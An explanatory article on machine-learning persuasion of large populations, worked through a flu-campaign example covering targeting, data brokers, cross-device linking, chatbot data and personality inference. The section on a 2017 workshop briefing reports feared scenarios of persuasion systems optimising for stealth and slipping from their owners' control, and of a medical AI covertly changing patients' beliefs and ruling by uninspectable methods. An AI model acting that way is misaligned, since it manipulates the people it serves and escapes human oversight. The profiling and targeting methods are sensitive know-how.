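# Personalised algorithmic persuasion of large populations: how machine learning could target beliefs and actions

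## What the idea is and where it comes from

Personalised algorithmic persuasion is the use of machine learning to decide whom to try to influence, with what message and when, in a population too large for anyone to know its members one by one. Machine learning is software that finds patterns in past data and uses them to make predictions about new cases. Advertisers, political campaigns, health services and governments all have reasons to want such a system, and many of them already run parts of it. The complete version is a loop of six steps:

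1. Collect data on the population, such as age, address, purchases and browsing.
2. Infer from the data what each person probably believes.
3. Predict how much a message would change what each person thinks or does.
4. Experiment, letting chance decide who gets which message, so that the predictions improve.
5. Allocate the budget, putting money and staff time where they should change most.
6. Deliver the messages, measure what people then do, and add the results to the data from step 1.

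An ordinary campaign also gathers data and picks an audience, but usually only once, before it starts. In the loop, every message is also a small test, and its results shape the next round of messages. Mistakes also carry over from one step to the next. If the data at step 1 mix up two people, the system's estimates of both people's beliefs will be wrong at step 2, and it may waste money on both at step 5.

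### A flu campaign as an example

Suppose a health authority wants more flu vaccinations among 1,000,000 adults. It can afford to have staff phone 100,000 of them, or one in ten. It has to choose whom to phone and what the callers should say. Choosing who receives a message is *targeting*, and changing the content of the message to fit the recipient is *tailoring*. The authority could do either without the other. It could choose a tenth of the adults carefully and read them all the same script, or it could phone a random tenth and use a different script for each person.

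The authority also has to decide what it wants to change. A *belief* is something a person takes to be true, for instance that the flu vaccine can cause flu. An *attitude* is a favourable or unfavourable view of something, such as a dislike of injections. An *action* is what the person does, such as getting vaccinated or staying at home. People's actions often don't match their beliefs or attitudes. Someone may accept every fact about the vaccine but never find a free afternoon to get it, or think it pointless but get it every year because an employer asks. Since the authority counts vaccinations, a call that offers an appointment might raise that number more than a call that corrects a false belief.

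The *treatment effect* of a call is the difference it makes to an outcome, compared with no call or a different one. For a single adult, Y(1) is the outcome with a call and Y(0) is the outcome without one, where an outcome of 1 means vaccinated and 0 means unvaccinated. The effect is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe it, because the authority either calls that adult or does not. But the authority can estimate the average effect over many people by running a *randomised experiment*, in which chance decides who gets a call. Later differences between the groups are then due to the call, apart from some chance variation. If 50% of the uncalled group and 56% of the called group get vaccinated, the estimated average effect is 6 *percentage points*, the unit for differences between percentages.

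Chance differences between the groups can be large. Suppose the authority calls 10,000 adults at random, leaves another 10,000 alone, and finds vaccination rates of 52% and 50%. The standard error of the difference is about √(0.25/10,000 + 0.25/10,000), or 0.7 points, so the estimated effect of 2 points has a margin of roughly 1.4 points either way. The experiment has used a tenth of the calls, and it estimates only the average effect across the whole population, not which adults the calls persuaded.

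That last piece of information is worth a great deal, as some invented figures show:

| Adults | Vaccinated without a call | Vaccinated after a call | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 who have decided to go | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 400,000 who have decided against it | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| 200,000 who may or may not get round to it | 50% | 60% | 10 points |

The average effect is 2 points, so 100,000 calls made at random produce about 2,000 extra vaccinations. If the authority could identify the undecided adults and call only them, the same number of calls would produce 10,000. If it called the people who seemed keenest on vaccination, it would produce none. The effect that a model predicts for people with given characteristics is called *uplift*. The authority needs to rank people by uplift, which is harder to predict than who will get vaccinated. Even with perfect targeting,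 the calls would raise the vaccination rate of the whole population only from 50% to 51%. One targeting method can be five times as effective as another and still barely change the overall rate if each contact has a small effect and the number of contacts is limited.

Real people's responses to persuasion are less regular than those in the table. *Heterogeneity in the effects of online persuasion* describes two experiments that repeatedly exposed the same participants to different influence strategies to estimate each strategy's effect on each participant. The effects varied widely, and for many participants the estimate was negative. The authority's calls might therefore put some people off, in which case it would do better not to call them, even if calls cost nothing.

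*Persuasion*, broadly, is trying to change someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication. *Manipulation* is harder to define, but the word usually covers influence that bypasses a person's judgement by deceiving them, exploiting a known bias or hiding the influence's purpose. Some researchers distinguish the two by whether the person is aware of the attempt. Harri Oinas-Kukkonen, who studies persuasive technology, says in Aalto EE's *The Desire Factory* that persuasion requires this awareness, and that influence without such transparency should have another name. A caller who begins by explaining who is ringing and why meets this requirement, but a news feed that the authority has quietly reordered to promote stories about flu deaths does not, even if every story is true. Much modern advertising falls in between, because people can see that it is advertising but seldom know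 why it was shown to them in particular. *Covert persuasion* is influence whose purpose the recipient does not know.

### The 2017 workshop and its forerunners

Researchers had described most of the loop, and built some of it, before anyone presented it as a single danger from AI. *Adaptive Persuasive Messages in an E-Commerce Setting* (Kaptein, 2011) reported on an online shop that learned which influence strategies worked on which customers. The shop used Bayesian learning, which starts from a rough estimate and revises it with each new observation, and it earned more revenue than a version that did not adapt. *Engineering the public* (Tufekci, 2014) described six developments that were changing political campaigns, including the move from targeting demographic groups to targeting individuals, the opacity of the computer models, and digital media that allow experiments in real time. Tufekci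 worried that these tools gave more power to whoever had the money and access to use them, and that the public could not hold those people to account.

An early statement of the whole system comes from a workshop held by Arizona State University's Origins Project on 24–26 February 2017. *Envisioning and Addressing Adverse AI Outcomes*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, names the organisers as Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of CSER; Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft; and Lawrence Krauss, the physicist who ran the Origins Project. According to a Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral, about 40 people took part, and Tallinn and Elon Musk paid for the workshop. Participants had to submit worst-case scenarios as homework. The scenarios had to be realistic, use technology that existed or looked possible, and be set five to 25 years ahead.

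The organisers combined these submissions with their own ideas in a briefing on six kinds of adverse outcome, according to their letter to participants, which Krauss (2017) forwarded in *Adverse Outcomes & Teams for Origins Project Scientific Workshop*. For each outcome, they appointed a red team to work out how to make it more damaging, longer-lasting or harder to stop, and a blue team to work out how to prevent or soften it. The sessions were closed to the public. Krauss sent the briefing to Jeffrey Epstein a few days before the meeting, and a scan of it is among the files on Epstein that the US Justice Department released.

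The second part of Arizona State University's 2017 briefing *Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* concerns democracy, information and identity. It credits Horvitz, CSER's Shahar Avin and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the machine-learning theorist David McAllester, and unnamed others, without saying who wrote what. One paragraph describes nearly the whole loop, in which machine learning could work with three other methods towards "monitoring, understanding, and then working to influence the beliefs and actions" of large populations.

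One of those methods is *active learning*, in which the model chooses which data to collect next so that it learns the most for a given cost. If the health authority has plenty of results for pensioners and almost none for students, its next test calls should perhaps go to students, even though they look unpromising. Another is expected-value decision making. For each possible action, the system multiplies the value of every outcome by its probability, adds up the products and picks the action with the highest total. With the invented figures above, a call to an undecided adult is worth a tenth of a vaccination, and a call to anyone else is worth nothing. The last method is the optimal allocation of scarce resources. The contributors' examples were dollars and human effort, and the 100,000 calls are another.

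In the same paragraph, Arizona State University's briefing describes how the loop would use data from large populations "across multiple devices and services" to infer people's psychology and beliefs. The loop would then produce "persuasive flows of sequences of information", so the system would plan several messages in order. The authority might send a letter about flu in the district one week and ring the next. Even if the letter persuaded nobody by itself, it could be worth sending if it made the call more persuasive.

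The contributors added that such a system might optimise for its own stealth, and did not explain how. An operator could ask for stealth, but it could also arise without anyone asking. If people respond better to messages they do not recognise as part of a campaign, a system optimised only for responses will drift towards such messages.

### What the contributors feared

Much of the concern in Arizona State University's briefing is that personalised persuasion could put "massive power in the hands of a few", and that leaders might come to depend on it to win and keep office. The contributors imagined personalised Wikipedia articles that would differ subtly between colleagues and drastically between people in different countries or political parties. They expected a society informed this way to lose any shared picture of reality, and with it the ability to act together on large problems.

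In their sample trajectory, which involves no tyrant, customised advertising keeps making money while newspapers and charities that supply information struggle. More and more of these sources then sign up with brokers who customise their content in exchange for a share of advertising revenue. Billions of versions circulate and change by the hour, so nobody oversees them properly. The effect is very harmful for some minority of readers, especially less privileged ones, but an average treatment effect would hide that harm completely.

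The contributors also worried that the owners might over time lose control of their systems, or become unaware of what the systems were doing, and that they "may believe the propaganda themselves". The text gives no mechanism for this, but one possibility is that the owners read the same news their system shapes. They also judge the system by its own measurements, and if it chooses messages purely by results, it may settle on a falsehood that works. The health authority could achieve excellent vaccination figures while the population, including its own staff, believes something untrue about flu. The contributors thought that in the longer term, one or more systems might persuade and control populations with no human in charge. They thought this could happen if people adopted filters to protect themselves from manipulation, and those filters began to pool and interpret information on everyone's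 behalf.

The sixth part of Arizona State University's briefing credits Gireeja Ranade with a scenario closer to the flu campaign. "AI-consult" begins as an assistant that listens in on medical consultations and advises the doctor. It works, costs fall, and the law comes to guarantee it access to nearly all relevant data. By 2040 it has begun to nudge patients and change their beliefs to meet its health targets, and nobody can tell whether its designers built that ability in or it emerged. By 2050 AI systems govern how people live, using methods that no human can inspect. Most people are healthier and happier for it, but the few who opt out do badly. There also seem to be fewer disabled people than expected, and researchers can do little to find out why because the system controls the health data. The persuasion in this scenario is a by-product of pursuing a goal that almost everybody shares,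 and nobody sets out to manipulate anyone.

Horvitz raised the subject again that year in *AI, people, and society*, an editorial for *Science* (Horvitz, 2017). He listed "precision manipulation aimed at persuasion" among the imminent concerns about AI, separate from longer-term questions about superintelligence. He also told an interviewer that AI-driven marketing and propaganda was one of his deepest concerns, and a much more immediate one than anything in *The Terminator* (Junn, 2017, *Forget killer robots*). He said military psychological operations were still "all done by hand" and asked people to imagine machines doing them.

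The briefing's contributors thought that by 2030 anyone would probably be able to produce a four-paragraph email that read as though a close friend of the recipient had written it. Language models, the AI systems that produce text and hold conversations, can already do that, so the briefing was if anything too cautious about what computers would be able to write.

Arizona State University's briefing offers very little evidence on whether any of this changes minds. Its contributors wrote that early uses of these methods had "reportedly" helped to influence recent American presidential elections, as well as those of 2008 and 2012. Barack Obama's winning campaign in 2012 was famous for its voter models. The reading list for that part has seven entries, six of which are press articles or promotional material. Most of the six are about Cambridge Analytica, the British firm that sold psychological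 profiles of voters, and they include the firm's own website and a piece presenting its chief executive's views. The seventh is a computer-graphics paper on altering faces in video.

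## Collecting and linking data across devices and services

The loop starts with data. Suppose that Maria, one of the million adults in the flu campaign, lives in an American city with her mother and brother. She means to get a flu jab but may not get round to it, so she is worth calling. The health authority has her name, date of birth, phone number and last recorded address. Other organisations hold almost everything else that might distinguish her from her neighbours, and they file it under different identifiers, such as an email address at a shop, a code on her phone and another code in her browser.

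### Voter files, brokers and phones

American states keep lists of registered voters that record each person's name and address and which elections they voted in, but not whom they voted for. Political campaigns and the companies that serve them obtain these lists, add phone numbers and consumer data, and use the result as a master list of people. States have different rules on who may use a list and for what, so a health authority might not be allowed to use one. Maria's entry would be of little help anyway, because she has moved since she registered four years ago.

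*Data brokers* are companies that gather and sell personal information, mostly about people who have never dealt with them. According to the Federal Register's *Mobilewalla, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), one broker, Mobilewalla, buys consumers' location data and phone numbers from other brokers and collects nothing directly from consumers. A mistake by one broker can therefore pass to the next, and Maria has no obvious way to find out who made it.

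Location data usually come from phone apps. If Maria lets a weather app read her location, the app or software inside it may pass that location to other companies. Each record typically has a time, a set of coordinates and an *advertising identifier*, a code that lets advertisers recognise the same phone in different apps. These records can identify Maria without her name, because very few people could own a phone that is usually at one address at night and another during working hours.

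Brokers also get these data from advertising auctions. In *real-time bidding*, an app or website auctions the space for an advert while the page loads. When Maria opens the weather app, it sends an exchange a description of the space and of her, which can include her advertising identifier and precise location. The exchange forwards this to many possible advertisers, whose software decides in a fraction of a second what to bid. The winner's advert appears, but the losing bidders have also received her data. *Unpacking Real Time Bidding* (2024), by staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), repeats experts' warnings that few if any technical controls stop losing bidders from keeping the data.

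The FTC alleged that between January 2018 and June 2020 Mobilewalla collected more than 500 million advertising identifiers together with precise locations, and that it kept data from ad auctions it had lost. About 60% of its location data in that period came from auctions, according to MediaPost's *FTC Restricts Mobilewalla From Collecting RTB Location Data*. The number of people must be lower than the number of identifiers, because one person can own several devices or reset the identifier on one. But Mobilewalla had not anonymised the locations, so a buyer could have traced many of them to a particular home.

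The complaint also said that the company used visits to pregnancy centres to build an advertising audience of pregnant women, and that it produced a report on people who protested after the death of George Floyd, including their racial backgrounds and whether they lived in the city where they protested. MediaPost quotes another allegation, that Mobilewalla drew a virtual boundary around the homes of nurses so that a client could poach them for a competitor. This resembles the flu campaign because the client wanted particular people to take a particular action.

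Mobilewalla settled, so no court tested these claims. The FTC's final order bans it from selling sensitive location data and from using auctions to collect data for any purpose except bidding. The FTC also acted against Gravy Analytics, which allegedly inferred people's medical decisions, political activities and religious views from their movements and sold that information, according to AdExchanger's *Reflecting On The FTC's Latest Settlements With Sellers Of Sensitive Location Data*. Hunton's *FTC Finalizes Orders Against Data Brokers Over Sensitive Location Data* reports that Gravy suffered a data breach days before the order against it became final.

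### Joining the records together

At this point Maria's phone, laptop and shop account are still separate records. *Cross-device linking* is working out that they belong to one person.

The most reliable way to link Maria's data across two services is to match something she has typed into both, such as an email address. Companies often compare *hashed* addresses. A hash function turns an address into a random-looking string of characters, and the same address always produces the same string, so two companies can find the customers they share without exchanging readable lists. Hashing gives Maria limited protection, because anyone who already has her address can compute the string and search for it.

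Cox (2026), in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*, bought adverts in ChatGPT to see how this kind of matching works there. An advertiser can upload email addresses or phone numbers, hashed or not, or the advertising identifiers of Android phones. OpenAI looks for ChatGPT users with the same details, and the advertiser can then target them. An OpenAI spokesperson told Cox that the advertiser needs at least 25,000 matched users to do this. If half of the health authority's entries matched, it would need a list of 50,000 people to show any of them an advert this way.

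A login can also link browsing to an account without anyone uploading a list. A *cookie* is a small file that a website stores in a browser to recognise it later. The security blogger Buchodi (2026), in *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector*, found that OpenAI sets a cookie tied to the user's ChatGPT account. Companies that advertise on ChatGPT put OpenAI's tracking code on their own websites. When Maria visits one of those sites, her browser can send OpenAI the cookie's identifier and details of the page, such as the product she is viewing. Buchodi reproduced the whole process on one phone and, over several months, recorded 936 advertisers' tracking codes on 1,029 website addresses.

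When two records have no login or address in common, a company can use *probabilistic matching*, which estimates the chance that two devices have the same owner from clues such as shared networks, places and times. Suppose three tablets connect to the wifi in Maria's flat every night, one for each member of the family. The network identifies the household, but the odds that any one tablet is Maria's are only 1 to 2. Suppose one of them also connects to the network at her workplace. If her tablet had a 50% chance of doing that and a relative's had a 2% chance, the connection is 25 times as likely if the tablet is hers. Multiplying the odds by 25 gives 25 to 2, or a probability of about 93%.

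These probabilities are invented, and a real system would have to estimate them from devices with known owners. The result also depends on the system interpreting the clue correctly. If Maria's brother works in the same building, use of the workplace network doesn't distinguish his tablet from hers, but the system would still calculate 93%.

The *match rate* is the share of records for which a company finds a partner, and the *error rate* is the share of those pairs that join two different people. A company can easily raise its match rate by accepting weaker evidence, but this usually raises the error rate too. The match rate is also much easier to measure, because the company only has to count the pairs, whereas finding errors requires checking the pairs against the truth. Errors may not matter to a shoe shop, which loses very little money if an advert reaches Maria's brother by mistake,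 but they should matter a great deal to someone trying to work out what Maria believes.

Suppose the system wrongly links Maria's profile to her mother's tablet. Her mother reads about retirement and books a flu jab online every October. The combined profile looks like that of someone who always gets vaccinated, so the system puts Maria among the 400,000 adults who have already decided to go, and nobody calls her.

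The figures from the flu campaign give an idea of how much such mistakes reduce a campaign's effect. With perfect profiles, 100,000 calls to undecided adults produced 10,000 extra vaccinations. If bad links replaced 10% of all profiles with those of randomly chosen other adults, 92,000 of the calls would still reach undecided people and the campaign would produce 9,200 extra vaccinations. If half the profiles were wrong, it would produce 6,000, three times as many as calling at random. Targeting can still work with quite a lot of bad linking if the errors are random. They probably aren't, since families who share devices and a network are easier to confuse than people who live alone. A campaign could therefore do well on average while repeatedly missing crowded households.

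Bad links also distort the experiments. If the authority matches 10% of people to a random other person's vaccination status, a call that raises vaccination by 10 percentage points will appear to raise it by about 9.

### Conversations with AI assistants

The records described so far cover where Maria goes and what she clicks on. She might also tell an AI assistant that needles frighten her, or that her uncle caught flu from the vaccine. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), the marketing researcher Jacob Teeny points out that people often treat chatbots as confidants, and that a chatbot could also prompt them to reveal things that would help to target them. Chat histories can be long. For *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of health privacy, 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria donated 202,590 conversations, or about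 160 each.

Assistants also condense these conversations into notes. ChatGPT's *memory* stores facts about a user for later chats. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 of these entries from 80 people who donated their data. ChatGPT created 96% of the entries without an explicit request. Just over half contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure in career decisions, and 28% contained personal data as European law defines it. OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless asked, but 35% of the participants had health information in memory.

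The sample was small and consisted of regular users, nearly three-quarters of them men. Dash and colleagues also used a language model to label the entries, and its labels for personal data agreed with those of human checkers only 74% of the time, so the percentages are rough. They judged 84% of the entries to be based directly on what the user had said. The other 16% may still be correct, but a system that treated every entry as a fact about Maria could be wrong about her.

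These data now help to choose adverts. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026 and by August had extended them to the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). ChatGPT reaches 1.2 billion people a week, although only adults on its Free and Go plans see adverts (OpenAI, *Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). The current conversation always influences which advert appears, and past chats and memory can too if the user has personalisation switched on (OpenAI, *Ads in ChatGPT*). Personalised adverts were not yet available in the European Economic Area, but OpenAI's EU privacy policy already provides for using past chats with the user's consent (Cornelißen, *ChatGPT-Werbung*, 2026).

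Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise the adverts and posts they see on its platforms. A user who chats about hiking might see adverts for boots and posts from hiking groups. Meta combines these data across the accounts a user has added to the same Accounts Center, so users link their own data across devices. Users cannot opt out of having their chats used, according to TechRadar's *Your chats with Meta AI will start affecting what ads you see*.

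OpenAI does not place adverts near conversations about health or politics, and does not accept political advertising in ChatGPT. Meta says it does not use chats about health, politics or religion to select adverts, but its announcement does not rule out using posts on those subjects. OpenAI's rule would stop the health authority from placing an advert beside Maria's question about flu vaccines. The authority couldn't read the question either, because OpenAI gives advertisers only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. Advertisers can pay for targeting based on what a platform has learned about Maria, but they don't receive her profile.

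### The Character.AI sale

A company's promises about its users' chats are less certain if it goes bankrupt. Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented AI characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and put its assets up for sale. *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that forty-two attorneys general objected. The sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Some users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with "therapist" characters. Along with the chats, the sale included profiles, IP addresses and the risk scores Character.AI had given to users it had flagged. In its privacy policy, the company had told users that it did not sell personal information for money.

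*Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contract a buyer signed in November required a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without anyone's further consent. Character.AI's privacy assurances would lapse when the sale closed, and the buyer made no privacy commitments for the period after that.

The same buyer won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied selling user data to a data buyer. It said the new owner would keep the service running and was committed to its privacy standards. It also said that users' information was moving so that they could keep their accounts and chat histories, and that the accounts and data of under-18s would not transfer. The sale still needed court approval, with a hearing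 due on 7 and 8 December.

The company's explanation is plausible, because a chat service without its chats would lose many of its users. But the attorneys general were worried about what the buyer would be free to do later, and a statement of good intentions doesn't resolve that concern. The price is also strikingly low, at roughly $1.70 for each adult American account, including the brand, the apps and the AI models.

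### Where the profile fails

Some people barely appear in any of these sources. They may not be registered to vote, own a smartphone or log in to anything. Others are missing from one platform for reasons unrelated to flu. For example, subscribers to ChatGPT's more expensive plans see no adverts, so the health authority could not pay to reach them there. Adding more data on people who are already well covered does not fill these gaps.

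Records also go out of date. If Maria has moved, a letter to her address on the voter list would reach whoever lives there now. The authority's call might also reach a stranger if she has changed her number, and if the stranger then gets vaccinated, the system may count the call as a success with Maria.

People and software companies also block identifiers. Apple requires iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps, and its Safari browser blocks third-party cookies by default. An Android user can delete the phone's advertising identifier. If Maria resets hers, a broker may see one phone vanish and another appear. An experiment that assigns messages by identifier could then put her in both the group that gets the message and the group that doesn't. People who block tracking may also be more suspicious of official messages than those who allow it, so results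 from people the system can follow may not apply to the rest.

Even a complete and correctly linked record may reveal little about what someone thinks. Maria's phone was at a pharmacy for 20 minutes one afternoon in October. She might have had her flu jab, waited while her mother had one, or bought shampoo.

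## Inferring personality, opinions and beliefs from data

The health authority cannot survey a million adults about flu vaccines, but it can survey a few thousand and use a model to guess what the rest think. To do this, it needs a *labelled sample*, a group of people for whom it has both the data and the answer it wants to predict. Suppose 5,000 adults answer a survey question about whether the flu vaccine can cause flu. Their answers are the labels. The authority turns its data on each person into numbers called *features*, such as age, pharmacy visits since September, and whether they follow a parenting page (1 if they do, 0 if they don't).

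A simple model multiplies each feature x by a weight b and adds up the results:

score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Software chooses the weights that bring the scores as close as possible to the survey answers. The authority can then compute a score for anyone about whom it has the same kinds of data, including Maria, who never saw the survey. To test the scores, it withholds some respondents' answers during fitting and then compares the predictions with those answers. This test covers only people like the respondents. If adults who distrust the authority refuse its surveys, the model could do well in the test but predict those adults' answers badly.

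### Facebook likes and personality

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) gave the best-known demonstration in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*. They had data on 58,466 American volunteers who had used a Facebook app called myPersonality. They built a table with a row for each volunteer and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, and put a 1 wherever a volunteer had liked something. They then used singular-value decomposition to compress the columns into 100 components, which capture the main patterns in what people like together, and took these components as their features.

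The main results were *AUCs* of 95% for telling African Americans from white Americans, 93% for men from women, and 85% for Democrats from Republicans. An AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random pair in the right order, for example by giving a random Democrat a more Democratic score than a random Republican. Guessing gives 50%. This measure differs from the share of people the model classifies correctly. The political task was easier than a campaign's would be, because the labels came from people who had put their politics on their profiles, and the test left out everyone who belonged to neither party.

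An AUC of 85% would still be very useful. Suppose the authority used a model with this AUC to distinguish the 200,000 undecided adults from everyone else, and called the 100,000 people with the highest scores. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, about 72,000 calls would reach undecided adults and produce 7,200 extra vaccinations, compared with 2,000 from random calls. With an AUC of 60%, which Kosinski and colleagues got when predicting whether a volunteer's parents had separated, the calls would produce about 3,100 extra vaccinations. Indecision about a flu jab is probably one of the harder things to predict, since few people express it in what they like online.

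The researchers measured personality using the *Big Five*, a standard set of traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. They measured accuracy by *correlation*, which is 0 when predictions and questionnaire scores are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly apart from scale. The model reached 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion, and 0.30 or less for the other three. When volunteers took the short questionnaire twice, their two openness scores correlated only 0.50, so the model's prediction of openness was nearly as informative as a second test, partly because the questionnaire itself was not very reliable.

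Youyou and colleagues (2015), in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, tested how well Facebook Likes predict personality, using 86,220 volunteers and a 100-item questionnaire. Predictions from Likes correlated 0.56 with people's own answers, compared with 0.49 for judgements by their Facebook friends. According to the University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection*, the computer needed ten Likes to judge personality more accurately than a colleague, 70 for a friend or flatmate, 150 for a family member and 300 for a spouse. Other work has mostly found lower accuracy. A meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues, reported in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*, found correlations of 0.29 to 0.40 between social-media traces and the Big Five, depending on the trait.

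A correlation in that range reveals little about one person. Squaring it gives the share of the variation that the prediction accounts for, so a correlation of 0.40 means 16%, as *Toward Psychoinformatics* explains. If scores follow a bell curve, a model with correlation r puts someone on the correct side of the average with probability ½ + arcsin(r)/π:

| Correlation | Variation accounted for | Chance of the correct side of the average |
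|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 16% | 63% |
| 0.56 | 31% | 69% |

Suppose the average extraversion score is 50, and 95% of people score between 30 and 70. A model whose predictions correlate with true scores at r = 0.4 might predict 54 for Maria, but her true score could easily be between 36 and 72, a range only slightly narrower than before anyone collected her data. The same model is much better at choosing groups. If the authority picked the 100,000 adults with the highest predicted extraversion, their true average would be about 57, and roughly three-quarters of them would be more extraverted than average. An advertiser who can tolerate errors about individuals might find this accurate enough.

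### Language models that read conversations

Months of conversation with an AI assistant contain much more information about a person than their likes do. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) studied the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They first removed every message that their filter flagged as openly stating details such as the user's age, gender or religion. Then they used Llama 3.3, an open language model from 2024, to infer age group, gender and country from the remaining messages. The model didn't need a labelled sample of users because it had already learned associations between language and people from its training text.

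Llama's F1 score was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. F1 combines the share of the model's guesses for a group that were right with the share of the group's members it found, and a perfect score is 1. Always guessing "man" would have scored 0.52 for gender. For half of the users whose gender Llama came to identify reliably, it needed only the first 5% of their history.

The model identified only half of the women. In its written explanations, it often took technical questions as a sign that a user was a man, and it also took fluent English as a sign that a user was American. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, but here the mistakes fit the explanations. The model correctly identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over, which would be a serious failing in a flu campaign, since flu is most dangerous to older people. Stronger models might recover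 more, as Zaman and Garimella note, but they would not necessarily stereotype less.

Opinions were harder to infer than demographics. For 212 of the Indian participants, the researchers also had Google and YouTube histories and survey answers on religion, income and voting. The best score for religion was 0.83, from YouTube searches, but the best for voting preference was only 0.52, from ChatGPT. The voting score may be low because people rarely discuss politics with a chatbot. The researchers found political views in 1.5% of the messages that contained personal information, or about one in 200 of all messages.

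In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users and trained small language models to sort the users into three levels of each personality trait. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports that the best accuracy was 61% and that longer histories gave better results. With three equal groups, guessing would be right 33% of the time. The models beat chance in several cases but not all, and performed poorly on conscientiousness. Chats about relationships and personal reflection were especially useful for inferring extraversion.

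How accurately language models infer personality seems to depend a lot on what people are talking about. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, gave seven commercial language models people's streams of thought and daily video diaries. The models' scores agreed with participants' self-ratings about as well as, or better than, ratings by people who know them usually do, and the average of all seven models agreed best. But *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) tested models on interview transcripts and found correlations near zero for some questionnaire items. In *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, models without special training were the least accurate, and accuracy rose as researchers adapted the models to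 the task.

A chatbot can steer a conversation to learn more about the user's personality. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), a GPT-4 chatbot's estimates of users' personality traits had a correlation of 0.44 with their questionnaire scores when it was instructed to draw out that information, and 0.22 in more natural conversation. So an assistant that asks a user how she feels about needles will probably learn more than one that waits for her to mention them.

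### Estimating opinion district by district

The authority may not need to know what Maria thinks. To decide where to open clinics, it needs the share of adults in each district who intend to get vaccinated. Its survey of 5,000 is too small to answer this directly, because with 50 districts it has only about 100 respondents in each, and they won't be typical. Pollsters deal with this by *multilevel regression and poststratification*, usually shortened to MRP:

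1. Survey people and record characteristics that the census also records, such as age, sex, education and district.
2. Divide the population into small groups by those characteristics. Six age bands, two sexes, four levels of education and 50 districts make 2,400 groups, with about two respondents each.
3. Fit a multilevel model, which estimates each group's opinion partly from its own respondents and partly from similar groups elsewhere.
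4. Weight each group's estimate by its census count and add them up for each district.

The third step limits the influence of tiny samples on the model's estimates. Suppose three of the four young women surveyed in one group, or 75%, intend to get vaccinated, while the model predicts 40% based on similar women in other districts. If such groups typically differ by about 8 percentage points from one district to another, the model should give the four answers a weight of about 10%. Its estimate is then 0.1 × 75% + 0.9 × 40%, or 43.5%. With 400 respondents in the group, their answers would get most of the weight.

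The last step corrects for some groups being more likely than others to answer surveys. A hypothetical district has 10,000 adults, of whom 3,000 are under 40, 5,000 are aged 40 to 64, and 2,000 are 65 or older. The model estimates that 30%, 50% and 80% of these groups, respectively, intend to get vaccinated. The total is 900 + 2,500 + 1,600 = 5,000 people, or 50% of adults. If people aged 65 or older made up 40% of the respondents and people under 40 only 20%, the raw survey would have shown 58%.

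MRP can't correct for differences between respondents and non-respondents that the census doesn't record. If young people who trust officials answer the survey and those who distrust them hang up, giving the young respondents more weight amplifies that bias. MRP also estimates averages for groups, so the average for women of Maria's age and education in her district is often a poor guess at her own views.

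The authority could repeat the survey every week to track opinion, but small changes would be hard to detect. Even with a perfectly representative sample of 5,000 each time, the difference between two weeks has a margin of error of about 2 points either way. The perfectly targeted calls described earlier raised vaccination across the whole population by 1 point, so even a campaign that did as well as possible might not produce a detectable change in the surveys.

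### How beliefs depend on each other

Suppose the authority learns that many people think the flu vaccine is dangerous. Telling them it is safe may not work if the belief stems from something else, such as a general distrust of drug companies. Powell, Weisman and Markman (2018), in *Articulating lay theories through graphical models*, tried to map such connections between beliefs for childhood vaccines. They measured 13 beliefs and parents' intention to vaccinate by asking 1,130 people recruited online how far they agreed with a short set of statements for each.

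The researchers then used software to search for a *Bayesian network* that accounts for the correlations in the survey. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from one belief to another and never form a loop. Each arrow has a weight, which is the expected change in the second belief when the first rises by one unit and the other beliefs with arrows into the second stay the same. The researchers also imposed the rule that broad worldviews could influence specific claims about vaccines, but not the reverse.

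They fitted the network to 80% of the respondents and tested it on the other 226, predicting each belief from that person's other 13 scores. Across all the beliefs, predictions and answers correlated 0.825. This somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because people agree with some sets of statements much more than others, and that difference is easy to predict. The correlations for each of the 14 beliefs average about 0.68 and range from 0.30 for parental protectiveness to 0.90.

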